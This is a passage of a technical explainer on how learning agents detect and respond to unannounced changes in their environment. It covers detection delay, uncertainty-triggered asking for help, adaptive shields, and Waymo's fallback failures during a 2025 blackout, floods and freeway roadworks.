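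That scoring method also counts any alarm after the change as correct, however late. With an average run length of 10,000 steps and 1,000 steps after the change, a false alarm would go off in time to count as a detection in about 10% of the cases where the detector missed the change. A deadline reduces this problem. Gerogiannis and colleagues define latency as the time within which the alarm goes off with at least a chosen probability, whenever the change occurs. For safety this is more useful than an average, because a few quick alarms can't offset a group of very late ones.

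The most informative plot shows the violation rate by time since the switch. Let v(s) be the share of runs with a violation s stops after the switch. Summing v(s) − p₀ over these stops gives the excess harm, including harm during recovery, without assuming that the rate stays constant until the alarm. Tomashevskiy recorded the switches, violations and shield interventions needed for such a plot. But at a switching probability of 0.5, only one step in a thousand comes ten or more steps after the last switch, so the plot would have almost no data on longer recoveries.

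Even with isolated switches, the curve needs many runs. At a violation rate of 2%, 100 runs produce about two violations at each step, so a tester should group steps, perhaps twenty at a time. Runs that end early need separate attention because a simple average could make a policy look safer when its worst runs are cut short and contribute no further violations. This can happen in the diabetes simulator, which ends a run after a critical blood-sugar event.

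Randomly timed switches can miss the most dangerous moments. If the robot is driving fast toward a shelf 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 random switches will happen then. The tester should add switches at chosen moments and report those results separately. The tests should also include subtle shifts, which may do more harm before the alarm than obvious ones.

Suppose that all n switches pass without a violation. If p is the true chance that a switch leads to at least one violation, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of

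p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A hundred switches without a violation show only that the chance of a violation per switch is below about 3%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such switches. If one of n switches leads to a violation, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The switches must be independent and resemble those the robot will meet. A thousand steps after one switch still count as one test. If all the tests use the same wax, the limit applies to that wax and doesn't cover spilled oil.

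## Choosing what the agent does when it is unsure

A detector needs many readings to find a small change. With its cruder sensor, the warehouse robot needs about 295 slow stops to detect the wax. With uncertainty-triggered caution, the robot instead estimates how unsure it is about the current situation before each action, and above a threshold it slows down, asks, stops or hands over control. If the wax is glossy, the first camera image may look strange enough to trigger caution before the robot has braked at all.

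A sensitive threshold for caution causes frequent false triggers. If 1% of normal decisions exceed the threshold, a robot that decides once per second will become cautious about 36 times an hour. That rate is tolerable if the robot only slows down for two seconds each time, but not if each trigger sets off an alarm that closes the warehouse. The threshold for caution can therefore be far more sensitive than the threshold for an alarm, as long as the cautious response causes little disruption and is easy to undo.

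### Ignorance and chance

A robot can be unsure because it lacks experience, for instance with a new kind of shiny floor. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more data reduces it. A robot can also be unsure because the outcome depends on chance, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a worker behind a shelf might step out, and more images of the shelf won't help the robot predict whether that will happen. A supervisor's answer can make up for missing experience. Slowing down is usually better when the outcome depends on chance, unless the supervisor can see something the robot can't, such as the worker behind the shelf.

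Builders have several ways to estimate lack of experience:

- Disagreement within an ensemble (a set of separately trained networks) is one of the signals compared earlier. The builder pays for training all of them.
- Dropout sampling needs only one network. It switches off a random selection of the network's units, records the output and repeats this many times. The spread of the outputs stands in for an ensemble's disagreement, but every decision takes many passes.
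- Distance from past experience measures how far the current state lies from the nearest one in memory, or from the region where normal data lie.

Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, give formulas that separate the two kinds of uncertainty for a policy that chooses among actions:

- lack of experience = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log [pᵢ(a) / p̄(a)]
- chance = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log pᵢ(a)

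Here pᵢ(a) is the probability of action a on pass i, and p̄(a) is its average over all N passes. Suppose the robot can go left or right, and half the passes give left a probability of 1 while the other half give right a probability of 1. The first quantity is then ln 2, or about 0.69, and the second is 0. If every pass gives each direction a probability of one half, the values are reversed. Monteiro and colleagues trigger caution based on the sum, which is about 0.69 in both cases. The sum always equals the entropy (spread) of the average distribution p̄, so this trigger doesn't distinguish uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to chance.

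Both quantities also measure the agent's doubt about which action to choose, rather than danger. An agent choosing between two equally good routes around a pillar has a lot of doubt but is in no danger, and a matte wax endangers the agent without causing any doubt.

### When a question is worth its cost

If p is the probability that acting alone causes harm, the robot should ask when

p × (cost of the harm) > cost of asking

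Suppose the harm of a collision is scored at 500 and the inconvenience of a question at 2, on the same scale. The robot should ask when the probability of a collision, p, is above 2/500, or 0.004. At p = 0.01 the expected harm of acting is 5, so the robot should ask, and at p = 0.001 it is 0.5, so the robot should act.

The rule is correct, but it can lead to bad decisions when the probability is wrong. Suppose the robot's model estimates a 0.003 probability of collision when the true probability is 0.03. The robot calculates an expected harm of 1.5 and acts, but the true expected harm is 15. Over 1,000 such decisions, it causes about 30 collisions and a total harm of about 15,000, compared with 2,000 if it had asked each time.

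Lowering the threshold doesn't help on matte wax, because the model's danger estimate is no higher there than on concrete. Any threshold low enough to catch the waxed stops also triggers a question at every dry stop. With a stop every ten seconds, that makes 360 questions an hour, more than a supervisor could answer carefully.

The rule also assumes that the helper's advice removes the danger. If following it causes harm with probability q, asking is worthwhile only when p exceeds q by more than 0.004. A supervisor who watches the same camera feed may not notice the matte wax either. In that case p and q rise together, and asking does not reduce the risk.

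An agent can partly learn how much to rely on its helper. The agents in *Learning to Trust* (2025) inferred the helper's quality while they worked. When the helper's suggestions were random, one agent soon cut its questions to an average of 0.33 per trial. When the number of questions was limited, an agent that allowed for changes in the helper's quality adjusted faster than one that assumed it was constant.

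### Questions that come too late

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested uncertainty triggers for asking for help on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps toward a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test, where the agent tended to jump over it and keep running right. The agent could ask a second agent, which had trained under the test conditions, for the next action.

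Asking improved results at every threshold, but the agent mostly asked too late, when it reached the right-hand wall after passing the coin. The researchers had set each threshold from the agent's confidence during training, so that p% of training steps would have crossed it. In testing, the agent asked at close to p% of steps, so its confidence was hardly lower in the changed game than in the old one.

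Asking at random moments worked better than using any of the five measures based on the agent's action probabilities to decide when to ask. It worked about as well as using a detector that measured how far each observation was from normal ones. The random questions were spread throughout the run, so some came before the mistake.

To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained a policy on the test levels to decide when to ask. Given the image, it asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Given only the agent's internal features, it asked more often when the coin was absent, and mostly near ledges. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, because running right had always been enough, so no estimate computed from those features could have reacted to a misplaced coin.

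After a change, an agent can also ask the wrong questions because it is still confident in what it learned before. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025) compares a simulated agent that asks about whatever it is least sure of with one that asks at random. The first agent was more accurate for 500 steps. Then the right answers changed without notice, and its error rose above the random agent's and stayed higher for a while because it first had to undo strong beliefs.

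A larger comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), tested 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. At every step, the agent either acted itself or let an expert act, and each expert step reduced the reward. No method was consistently best, and all performed far worse than a near-optimal policy that had trained on the test conditions.

Their way of choosing among candidate rules before deployment is still useful. Under familiar conditions, they train a deliberately weakened copy of the agent and have the full agent act as its expert. They then deploy the rule that works best for this pair. But the weakened copy should perform about as badly as the real agent will after the shift, and builders seldom know how badly that will be when the shift is unannounced.

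### A guarantee for an agent that asks

Most learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, so it can try everything. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their agent acts for T steps without resets, and some of its actions are irreversible. It starts with no knowledge of its environment and never observes its reward. At each step it can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in that state.

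The measure of success is again regret, defined here as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and then follow their own paths. If the agent permanently disables itself on the first day, its regret therefore includes the reward it loses on every later day.

The proof needs assumptions about the mentor and about similar states:

- The mentor follows a fixed rule that maps each state to an action. The rule need not be optimal, but it must belong to a known class of limited complexity, which a number d measures.
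- Advice for one state is nearly right in similar states. If each state s is a list of n numbers, P gives the probabilities of the next state and π(s) is the mentor's action, then ‖P(s, π(s)) − P(s, π(s′))‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖. In words, using the advice for s′ in state s changes the probabilities of what happens next by at most L times the distance between the states.
- The next state must also be somewhat unpredictable. A number σ measures this, with 1 for the most spread-out case. A stricter limit on the mentor's rule can replace this assumption.

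The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. A learner proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The agent searches its memory for the nearest state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is farther away than a limit ε, the agent asks, copies the mentor and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. At random steps, with probability k/T, it also asks a question to improve the learner.

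Plaut and colleagues prove that with suitable ε and k, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. The exponent is below 1, so regret and questions per step both go to zero as T grows, which means that in the long run the agent does nearly as well as its mentor and rarely asks.

The proof first limits the added risk of catastrophe. Even in familiar states, the learner sometimes proposes a different action from the mentor's. It makes at most about (T/k)(d log T + 1/σ) such errors. Each one adds at most Lε to the risk, because the mentor chose the same action in a state no farther away than ε. The total added risk is therefore at most about

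L · ε · (T/k) · (d log T + 1/σ)

With ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), this shrinks toward zero as T grows. The agent also asks a limited number of questions about unfamiliar states, because a bounded region can hold only a limited number of states more than ε apart. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) had already proved a similar result for an agent that only has to avoid catastrophe.

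The new part is the bound on lost reward. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into the loss from taking worse actions in the states the agent visits and the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would. The probability of reaching worse states is at most the added risk above. Reaching them reduces reward by at most 1 per step for T steps, so the second loss is at most T times a quantity that goes to zero.

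In practice the guarantee is weak. With a million steps and two numbers per state, the random questions alone take up 10% of the steps, and with ten numbers per state, 53%. For two numbers per state and L, d and σ all equal to 1, the limit on added risk after a million steps is about 1.5, ignoring constants, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. It falls to 0.1 only after more than 10¹⁵ steps. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of distance between states. They have shown that safe learning without resets is possible in principle.

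### When a familiar state has new consequences

The theorem assumes that the transition law stays fixed and that the agent observes the whole state. Matte wax violates these assumptions, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the state included friction, states on the waxed floor would be far from those on the dry one, and the robot would ask. But then it would have to measure friction before it brakes.

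The result about catastrophe alone is more flexible because it allows the danger of an action in a given state to change from step to step. It still doesn't help here, because it compares the agent with a mentor whose answers depend only on the state. If the mentor answers "brake at one meter" for this image, a robot that follows the answer slides into the shelf, but its regret is zero because it did as well as the mentor would have. If the mentor hears about the wax and starts to answer "1.6 meters", the answers no longer depend only on the state, and the guarantee no longer applies.

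In familiar states, the robot asks questions only at random. The algorithm commits to an action before it uses the answer, so the answer can't change what the robot does at that stop. The algorithm also asks random questions less often when the planned run is longer, which is useful if the world stays fixed but a weakness if it may change. A builder who expects unannounced shifts should set a minimum rate of random questions that never falls, and have the robot act on the answers.

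### Asking a language model

Human mentors are slow and expensive, so Monteiro and colleagues use a language model as the helper. Their method, ASK, works with an already trained policy. At each step, it runs the policy 100 times with dropout, switching off a fifth of the units each time. If the total uncertainty exceeds a threshold, ASK sends the language model a description of the agent's position, the goal, the nearby tiles and the policy's suggested move. The language model replies with one move, but if the reply is unusable, ASK keeps the policy's move.

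The ASK experiments used a non-slippery version of FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole. A run earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. On new maps of the size used in training, ASK brought no real gain. On the largest maps, the policy averaged 0.79 both alone and with the largest language model, and one small model lowered the result to 0.71.

The gains came when a policy trained on 8×8 maps had to cross smaller maps. The language models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and three of them appear here.

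| Map | Policy alone | ASK, 7 billion | ASK, 32 billion | ASK, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5×5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 6×6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 7×7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

On these smaller maps, ASK consulted the language model at every step. The uncertainty estimate correctly marked the maps as unfamiliar, but it never had to pick out the dangerous moments. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a capable language model can rescue a failing policy, but little evidence about whether an agent can use uncertainty to decide when to ask for help. The column for the 7-billion-parameter model also shows that using uncertainty to trigger requests for help does not protect the agent from a poor model's advice.

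### A shield that estimates the hidden conditions

A system can react to matte wax only if it uses the results of its own actions. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, build a shield that does so:

1. **Estimate the dynamics.** Several networks g₁, …, gₖ learn beforehand from robots with different masses, friction and so on. The shield predicts the next state as b₁g₁(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a), and keeps refitting the weights b to the robot's recent movements. The policy receives these weights too.
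2. **Check for danger.** If no obstacle is near, the policy acts freely.
3. **Predict.** Otherwise the shield draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts the result of each.
4. **Subtract a margin.** An action's score is its predicted clearance minus the required clearance minus 2Γ. Γ is an error size that the predictions should exceed only 2% of the time. It counts twice because the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacle may be wrong.
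5. **Choose.** The shield picks at random among the best actions with positive scores. If there are none, it takes the one with the highest score.

Suppose the warehouse robot predicts a clearance of 0.66 meters, needs 0.5 meters and has a Γ of 0.05. The score is 0.06, so it can brake at the usual place. If Γ rises to 0.1, the score falls to −0.04 and the robot has to brake earlier.

Conformal prediction sets the margin Γ by ranking past errors. With 100 past errors and a 2% limit, Γ is the second-largest error. The first hard stop on wax adds a huge error at the top of the ranking, but Γ barely moves. It jumps after the second such stop. With 1,000 past errors, the jump takes twenty such stops. The margin therefore has its own detection delay, which grows with the amount of old data. Kwon and colleagues shorten this delay by using an adaptive version that adjusts the cutoff as errors come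 in and by using only errors from the current episode.

They prove that the long-run violation rate is at most

δ + e(1 − δ)

where δ is the 2% limit and e is the share of steps at which the shield finds no safe action. If e is 5%, the bound is 6.9%. The proof assumes that the predictions really do stay within Γ as often as intended, which is least certain right after a change. A robot that is already sliding toward a shelf may also have no safe action left.

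In the experiments, two simulated robots each performed four tasks, such as reaching a goal among obstacles. Gravity, friction, mass and other properties varied between episodes. The full method also penalizes risky actions during training. The shield checked candidate actions in 7% to 29% of steps, and the method made episodes run 5% to 45% slower.

The method's effect on safety depended on the underlying policy. The figures for training conditions compare the method, with ten candidate actions, against standard algorithms that were told the true physical properties. With one standard algorithm as the base, the violation rate fell in seven of the eight robot-task combinations, in one case from 13.4% to 2.4%. With another, it fell in four and rose in four. Each figure comes from only three training runs, so small differences mean little. Under physical conditions outside the training range,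 the full method combined few violations with high reward more consistently than the other algorithms.

None of these tests included a change in the middle of an episode. The shield also ran without its margin for the first 100 steps of each episode while it collected errors. In a warehouse, those could be the first 100 steps on wax. A safer design would start with a wide margin and narrow it as the predictions prove accurate.

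### Comparing the responses

| Response | Time until it protects | How easily it can be undone | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Starts at once | Easily | Late deliveries | Traffic from behind |
| Asking | Seconds or minutes | Easily, if the robot can wait safely | The helper's time | The helper may miss the change too |
| Shielding | One step, but longer if the dynamics have changed | Easily, since it acts on one action at a time | Computing time and blocked useful actions | Wrong predictions |
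| Stopping | The time it takes to brake | Usually easily, but a blocked aisle may need a person | Lost work | The place where the robot stops |
| Handing over | Until a person understands the situation | Less easily, since someone must decide when to return control | A person's full attention | A person who isn't ready |

Slowing is the best first response in the warehouse because it works even when the robot doesn't know what has changed. At 1.4 meters per second, the robot keeps its half-meter clearance even on wax, and at 0.7 meters per second it does so on a floor as slippery as ice. Slowing also makes the other responses, such as asking a supervisor, more useful. If the supervisor takes 20 seconds to answer, a robot moving at 2 meters per second drives 40 meters while it waits, and one moving at half a meter per second drives 10. The builder also has to decide what the robot does if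 no answer comes.

Stopping is sometimes dangerous, even as a last resort. A drone that stops its motors falls. Suppose the warehouse robot brakes hard on dry concrete while a forklift follows three meters behind at the same speed. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the forklift covers those three meters before it starts to brake. It then has only the 0.34 meters that the robot took to stop, and a loaded forklift needs more than that.

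The rule for asking extends to this choice. For each response, the robot adds the cost of the response to the probability of harm under it, multiplied by the cost of harm, and picks the lowest total. With a collision at 500 and illustrative probabilities:

| Response | Cost of the response | Probability of harm, empty aisle | Total | Probability of harm, forklift behind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
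| Continue | 0 | 0.03 | 15 | 0.03 | 15 |
| Slow down gradually | 1 | 0.004 | 3 | 0.01 | 6 |
| Stop at once | 4 | 0.001 | 4.5 | 0.06 | 34 |

Stopping is nearly as good as slowing in the empty aisle, but more than twice as bad as carrying on when a forklift is behind the robot. A robot that always stops when unsure would make the worst choice with the forklift behind it, however accurate its uncertainty estimate.

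To use such a table, the robot needs to predict what each response will lead to, an ability researchers seldom test on its own. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 benchmarks for agents that operate computers or robots. Only 5 explicitly assess whether an agent can anticipate the effects of its actions, and only 3 whether it can verify the outcome. Where the robot can't make these predictions reliably, the builder has to make them in advance, for instance by marking side bays where it may stop. The robot must then be able to reach a bay on a slippery floor, and the bay must be empty when it arrives.

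## Checking that the fallback works: robotaxis in a blackout, a flood and roadworks

A side bay with room for one warehouse robot can't shelter fifty that need it in the same minute. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a similar problem with its fleet on December 20, 2025. Its driverless cars can slow down, stop or ask remote staff for help when they are unsure. Over the next eleven months, a blackout, a flood, freeway roadworks and a series of storms tested all three responses. For most of these events, filings with regulators show what changed, whether the cars detected it and what they did next.

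### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars generally recognized the dark signals. In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) writes that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The car then waits for an answer. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from the week of the blackout, the company introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages.

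Some signals were dark by noon, and Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. A summary of a March 2026 hearing by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts the stops as cars and so reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, more than Waymo had in the area.

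*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account on behalf of the agency, the police, the fire department and the emergency dispatchers.

| | Waymo's account | The city's account |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the trouble | About 5 p.m. | Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car |
| Scale | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more | 42 separate reported incidents, compared with 6 on the Saturday before |
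| Cars that first responders moved | Two known cases | At least four incidents |
| After the suspension | Cars parked or returned to the depot | Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. |

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Waymo counted every long stop from its own data, while the city counted only what people reported, and its staff had more urgent work than filing reports. The car at the substation may also have stopped for some reason other than a dark signal.

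An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo car was in its way. Another car blocked a fire engine's route to a working fire. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. Stalled cars also blocked public transit vehicles in seven of the reported incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay.

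Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed answers on the hotline. The blackout therefore overwhelmed both the fallback and the hotline for reporting that the fallback had failed.

### How one shift overwhelms the helpers

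An example shows how this can happen. Its figures are invented, because Waymo declined at the hearing to give its ratio of remote staff to cars. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote assistants, and each request takes one minute to answer, so the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each car needs help once every 200 minutes, which makes 4 requests a minute and leaves the assistants idle most of the time. If the cars ran into difficulties independently, the chance of more than 20 requests in a given minute would be about two in a billion.

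In a blackout, the cars' difficulties are no longer independent. Suppose each car now asks for help after every 20 minutes of driving. The staff receive 40 requests a minute and answer 20, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute. If requests kept coming at this rate, the wait would grow without limit. A car would wait ten minutes if it asked ten minutes into the blackout, and an hour if it asked an hour in.

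In a real fleet the growth does stop eventually, but only because a waiting car isn't driving and so sends no new requests. The queue levels off when the cars still moving send exactly as many requests as the staff can answer:

moving cars / 20 minutes = 20 requests per minute

This gives 400 moving cars. The other 400 are standing at intersections, and each request takes 20 minutes.

| Situation | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Wait per request |
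|---|---|---|---|
| 20 assistants, one minute per answer | 400 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 30 assistants, one minute per answer | 600 | 200 | 7 minutes |
| 20 assistants, two minutes per answer | 200 | 600 | 60 minutes |
| 20 assistants, one minute per answer, cars ask a quarter as often | Nearly all | Very few | About a minute |

A traffic jam makes each case harder to resolve, and doubling the time per answer triples the wait. Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could have made delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would explain. Smith also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive can then waste time, because a car at the back of a jam can't move even after someone has cleared it to go.

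In the example, requests can rise fivefold, from 4 to 20 a minute, before any lasting queue forms. That may be why Waymo's cars coped for hours and then got into trouble quickly, although Waymo doesn't explain what caused the surge at 5 p.m. A small test can also mislead, because with 300 cars and the same 20 assistants, the same blackout would produce only 15 requests a minute and no lasting queue. A check that works in small outages, as Waymo's did, can therefore fail once the fleet has grown.

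The earlier rule for deciding whether to ask or act assumes that asking always causes the same delay. In a shared queue, the delay grows with every car already waiting, and each new request lengthens the wait for later ones. Suspending the ride service doesn't solve this right away, because the cars still have to return through the same dark intersections. Even if the power came back everywhere at once, the staff in the first row of the table would need about 24 minutes to clear the backlog.

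### What Waymo fixed after the blackout

Waymo made two changes that address the queue directly. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Each car had detected its own dark signal promptly, but the overload was visible only in the total number of requests, so the alert helps Waymo detect it sooner across the fleet. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Waymo product director told the hearing that cars in such a region don't need to contact remote staff at dark lights.

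The regional mark is the better of the two because it removes requests instead of warning that there are too many. One employee's judgment that the power is out can replace hundreds of separate confirmations. But police officers were directing traffic at some intersections that evening, and without confirmations a car has to recognize their signals on its own. If it can't, every car in the region may make the same mistake.

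Both changes also rely on communication with the cars. Smith points out that if the outage had cut all wireless links, the cars couldn't have received remote help. A builder should therefore give each car a time limit, after which it stops waiting and does something safe by itself, such as pulling out of the traffic lane. People disagree about whether waiting in the lane counts as a safe fallback. Smith argues that a car that pauses in active traffic where a human driver wouldn't should arguably count as level 3 automation, which relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4, which doesn't.

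The city wants regulators to require emergency plans from robotaxi companies, along with tabletop exercises and, on request, exercises on the road. It also wants companies to update the plans as their fleets grow, a demand the queue example particularly supports. There was an earlier warning on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers handling an emergency made five calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response. A drill with a few dozen simultaneous callers would probably have exposed the weakness before December.

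### The San Antonio flood

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept the car into a creek.

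The car detected the flood but responded wrongly, so a better flood detector wouldn't have prevented this. Slowing down suits the warehouse robot on wax, but a car that drives slowly into deep water can still lose control. Slowing only helps if the car uses the extra time to stop or turn around. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 (an illustrative figure), a car at 40 miles per hour needs about 41 meters to stop. Waymo doesn't say how far away the water was when the car detected it, so it isn't clear how much time the car had.

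Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. On the day of the accident, it had already restricted where and when they could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes. When it filed the report in May, it was still developing a final remedy.

The interim restrictions keep cars away from places that are likely to flood, but they don't change what a car does when it reaches deep water. A month later, on May 20, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in Atlanta and got stuck. The National Weather Service hadn't yet issued any flood alert, and the storm developed too quickly for Waymo's other internal triggers, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio in April.

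In effect, the restrictions had replaced the car's own detection with weather alerts, which are slower. In a sudden downpour, the car's sensors may pick up signs of the water before an alert arrives. Restricting the cars was a sensible stopgap, and Waymo applied it within a day, but a lasting fix has to make the car stop safely when it detects the water.

### Freeway construction zones

In the freeway cases, it is harder to tell whether the cars failed to recognize the change or responded badly to it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of the spring incidents, and the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) covers the autumn ones.

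| Date in 2026 | Place | What the cars did | Whether they recognized the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Phoenix | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones, in six events | No, according to Waymo |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks | Unclear |
| November 5 | Highway 101 near Burlingame | Three cars entered an active closure | Unknown |
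| November 6 | Highway 280 in San Francisco | One car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic | Unknown |

Waymo attributes the May incidents to its software putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the roadwork zone. In the first case, a car could have recognized the cones as a closure and still driven between them to avoid something it rated as more dangerous.

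Waymo took its cars off freeways on May 19 and later recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. The update was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them a higher priority and slow the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and by June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had the update. The Burlingame incident happened about 19 weeks after freeway driving resumed.

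On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department stressed that the November incidents had happened despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May 18 incidents. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo plans to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

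In their statements, neither the department nor Waymo explains whether the three cars at Burlingame recognized the closure. If the cars didn't recognize it, nothing triggered the new rule for slowing down, and Waymo needs better detection or better advance information about closures. If they did, their priorities are still wrong and a better detector would change little. To settle such questions, a builder should log what the system detected and which response it chose, each with a time stamp. The department's condition for lifting the ban covers both possibilities. Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

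The recurrence proves that the summer's fix was incomplete, but it doesn't show whether the fix helped. To judge that, we would need to know how many closures the cars encountered in those 19 weeks. If they encountered 1,000 and entered only the one at Burlingame, the 95% upper limit on the chance of entering a closure would be about 0.5%, by the calculation used earlier for test switches. If they encountered 50, it would be about 9%. The three cars count as one test because they ran similar software at the same closure and could easily have made the same mistake.

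The lack of injuries and collisions at Burlingame, which Waymo points out, is weak evidence of safety. Even if the three entries had been independent, seeing no collisions would be compatible with a collision risk of up to 63% per entry. The regulator was right to act on the incursions without waiting for an injury.

### Storms with a forecast

The storms of November 2026 were easier to prepare for, because forecasts gave Waymo warning before conditions changed. Waymo tracked the storm of November 18 in advance and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents. It paused service in the Bay Area at about 11 a.m., but some of its cars had already stalled on flooded streets.

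One Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) quotes local reports that it blocked one of the few passable lanes, and that other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get around it. Unlike the San Antonio car, this one stopped before the water, but its position endangered other drivers. The two events don't show whether Waymo's flood software had improved in between, because the recall concerned faster roads.

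Remote help was slow again. One rider's car stopped on Fell Street, and three specialists, one after another, took half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane. If every case took that long, the 20 assistants in the queue example could free only 40 cars an hour. Another rider's car pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half when it came to flooded streets. Pulling over that often makes for a poor ride, but it is a much better fallback than stopping in a lane.

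Before the next storm, Waymo announced on Sunday, November 22, that it would pause Bay Area service at 4 a.m. the next day, citing forecasts of severe rain and exceptionally high tides (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). The pause had no end date (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026). Stopping service before the storm avoids the main weakness of the blackout response, in which Waymo had to bring its cars back through the conditions that had stalled them. The pause also disrupted less travel than it usually would, because the city had asked people to avoid nonessential trips.

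But pausing service can't be the only response. After the Atlanta flood, Smith told Transport Topics that a pause was right in the short term, but that a robotaxi service must eventually be able to work in bad weather. Pausing also depends on a forecast that comes early enough to get the cars off the streets, and the Atlanta flood came before any alert.

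## Adapting to the new conditions without losing safe behavior

Pausing or slowing down protects people for a while, but if the new conditions last, the system has to learn to work in them. According to Tomashevskiy's survey, adapting safely means performance recovers quickly and the safety constraints hold in the meantime. Keeping the constraints is harder, because the learner is changing its policy when it has the least data about the new conditions.

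### Four responses to an alarm

After an alarm, the warehouse robot can keep its old policy under tighter limits, retrieve a policy stored from an earlier regime, restart learning, or keep updating the policy it has.

| Response | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits | Best first step, since it needs no new data | Works if the limits keep tightening | Enough for short spells |
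| Stored policy | Useful only if the robot has met the regime before | Poor fit for conditions in between | Best, once the robot recognizes the regime |
| Restart | Suits a lasting change to something entirely new | No clear moment to restart | Wasteful, since the old regime returns |
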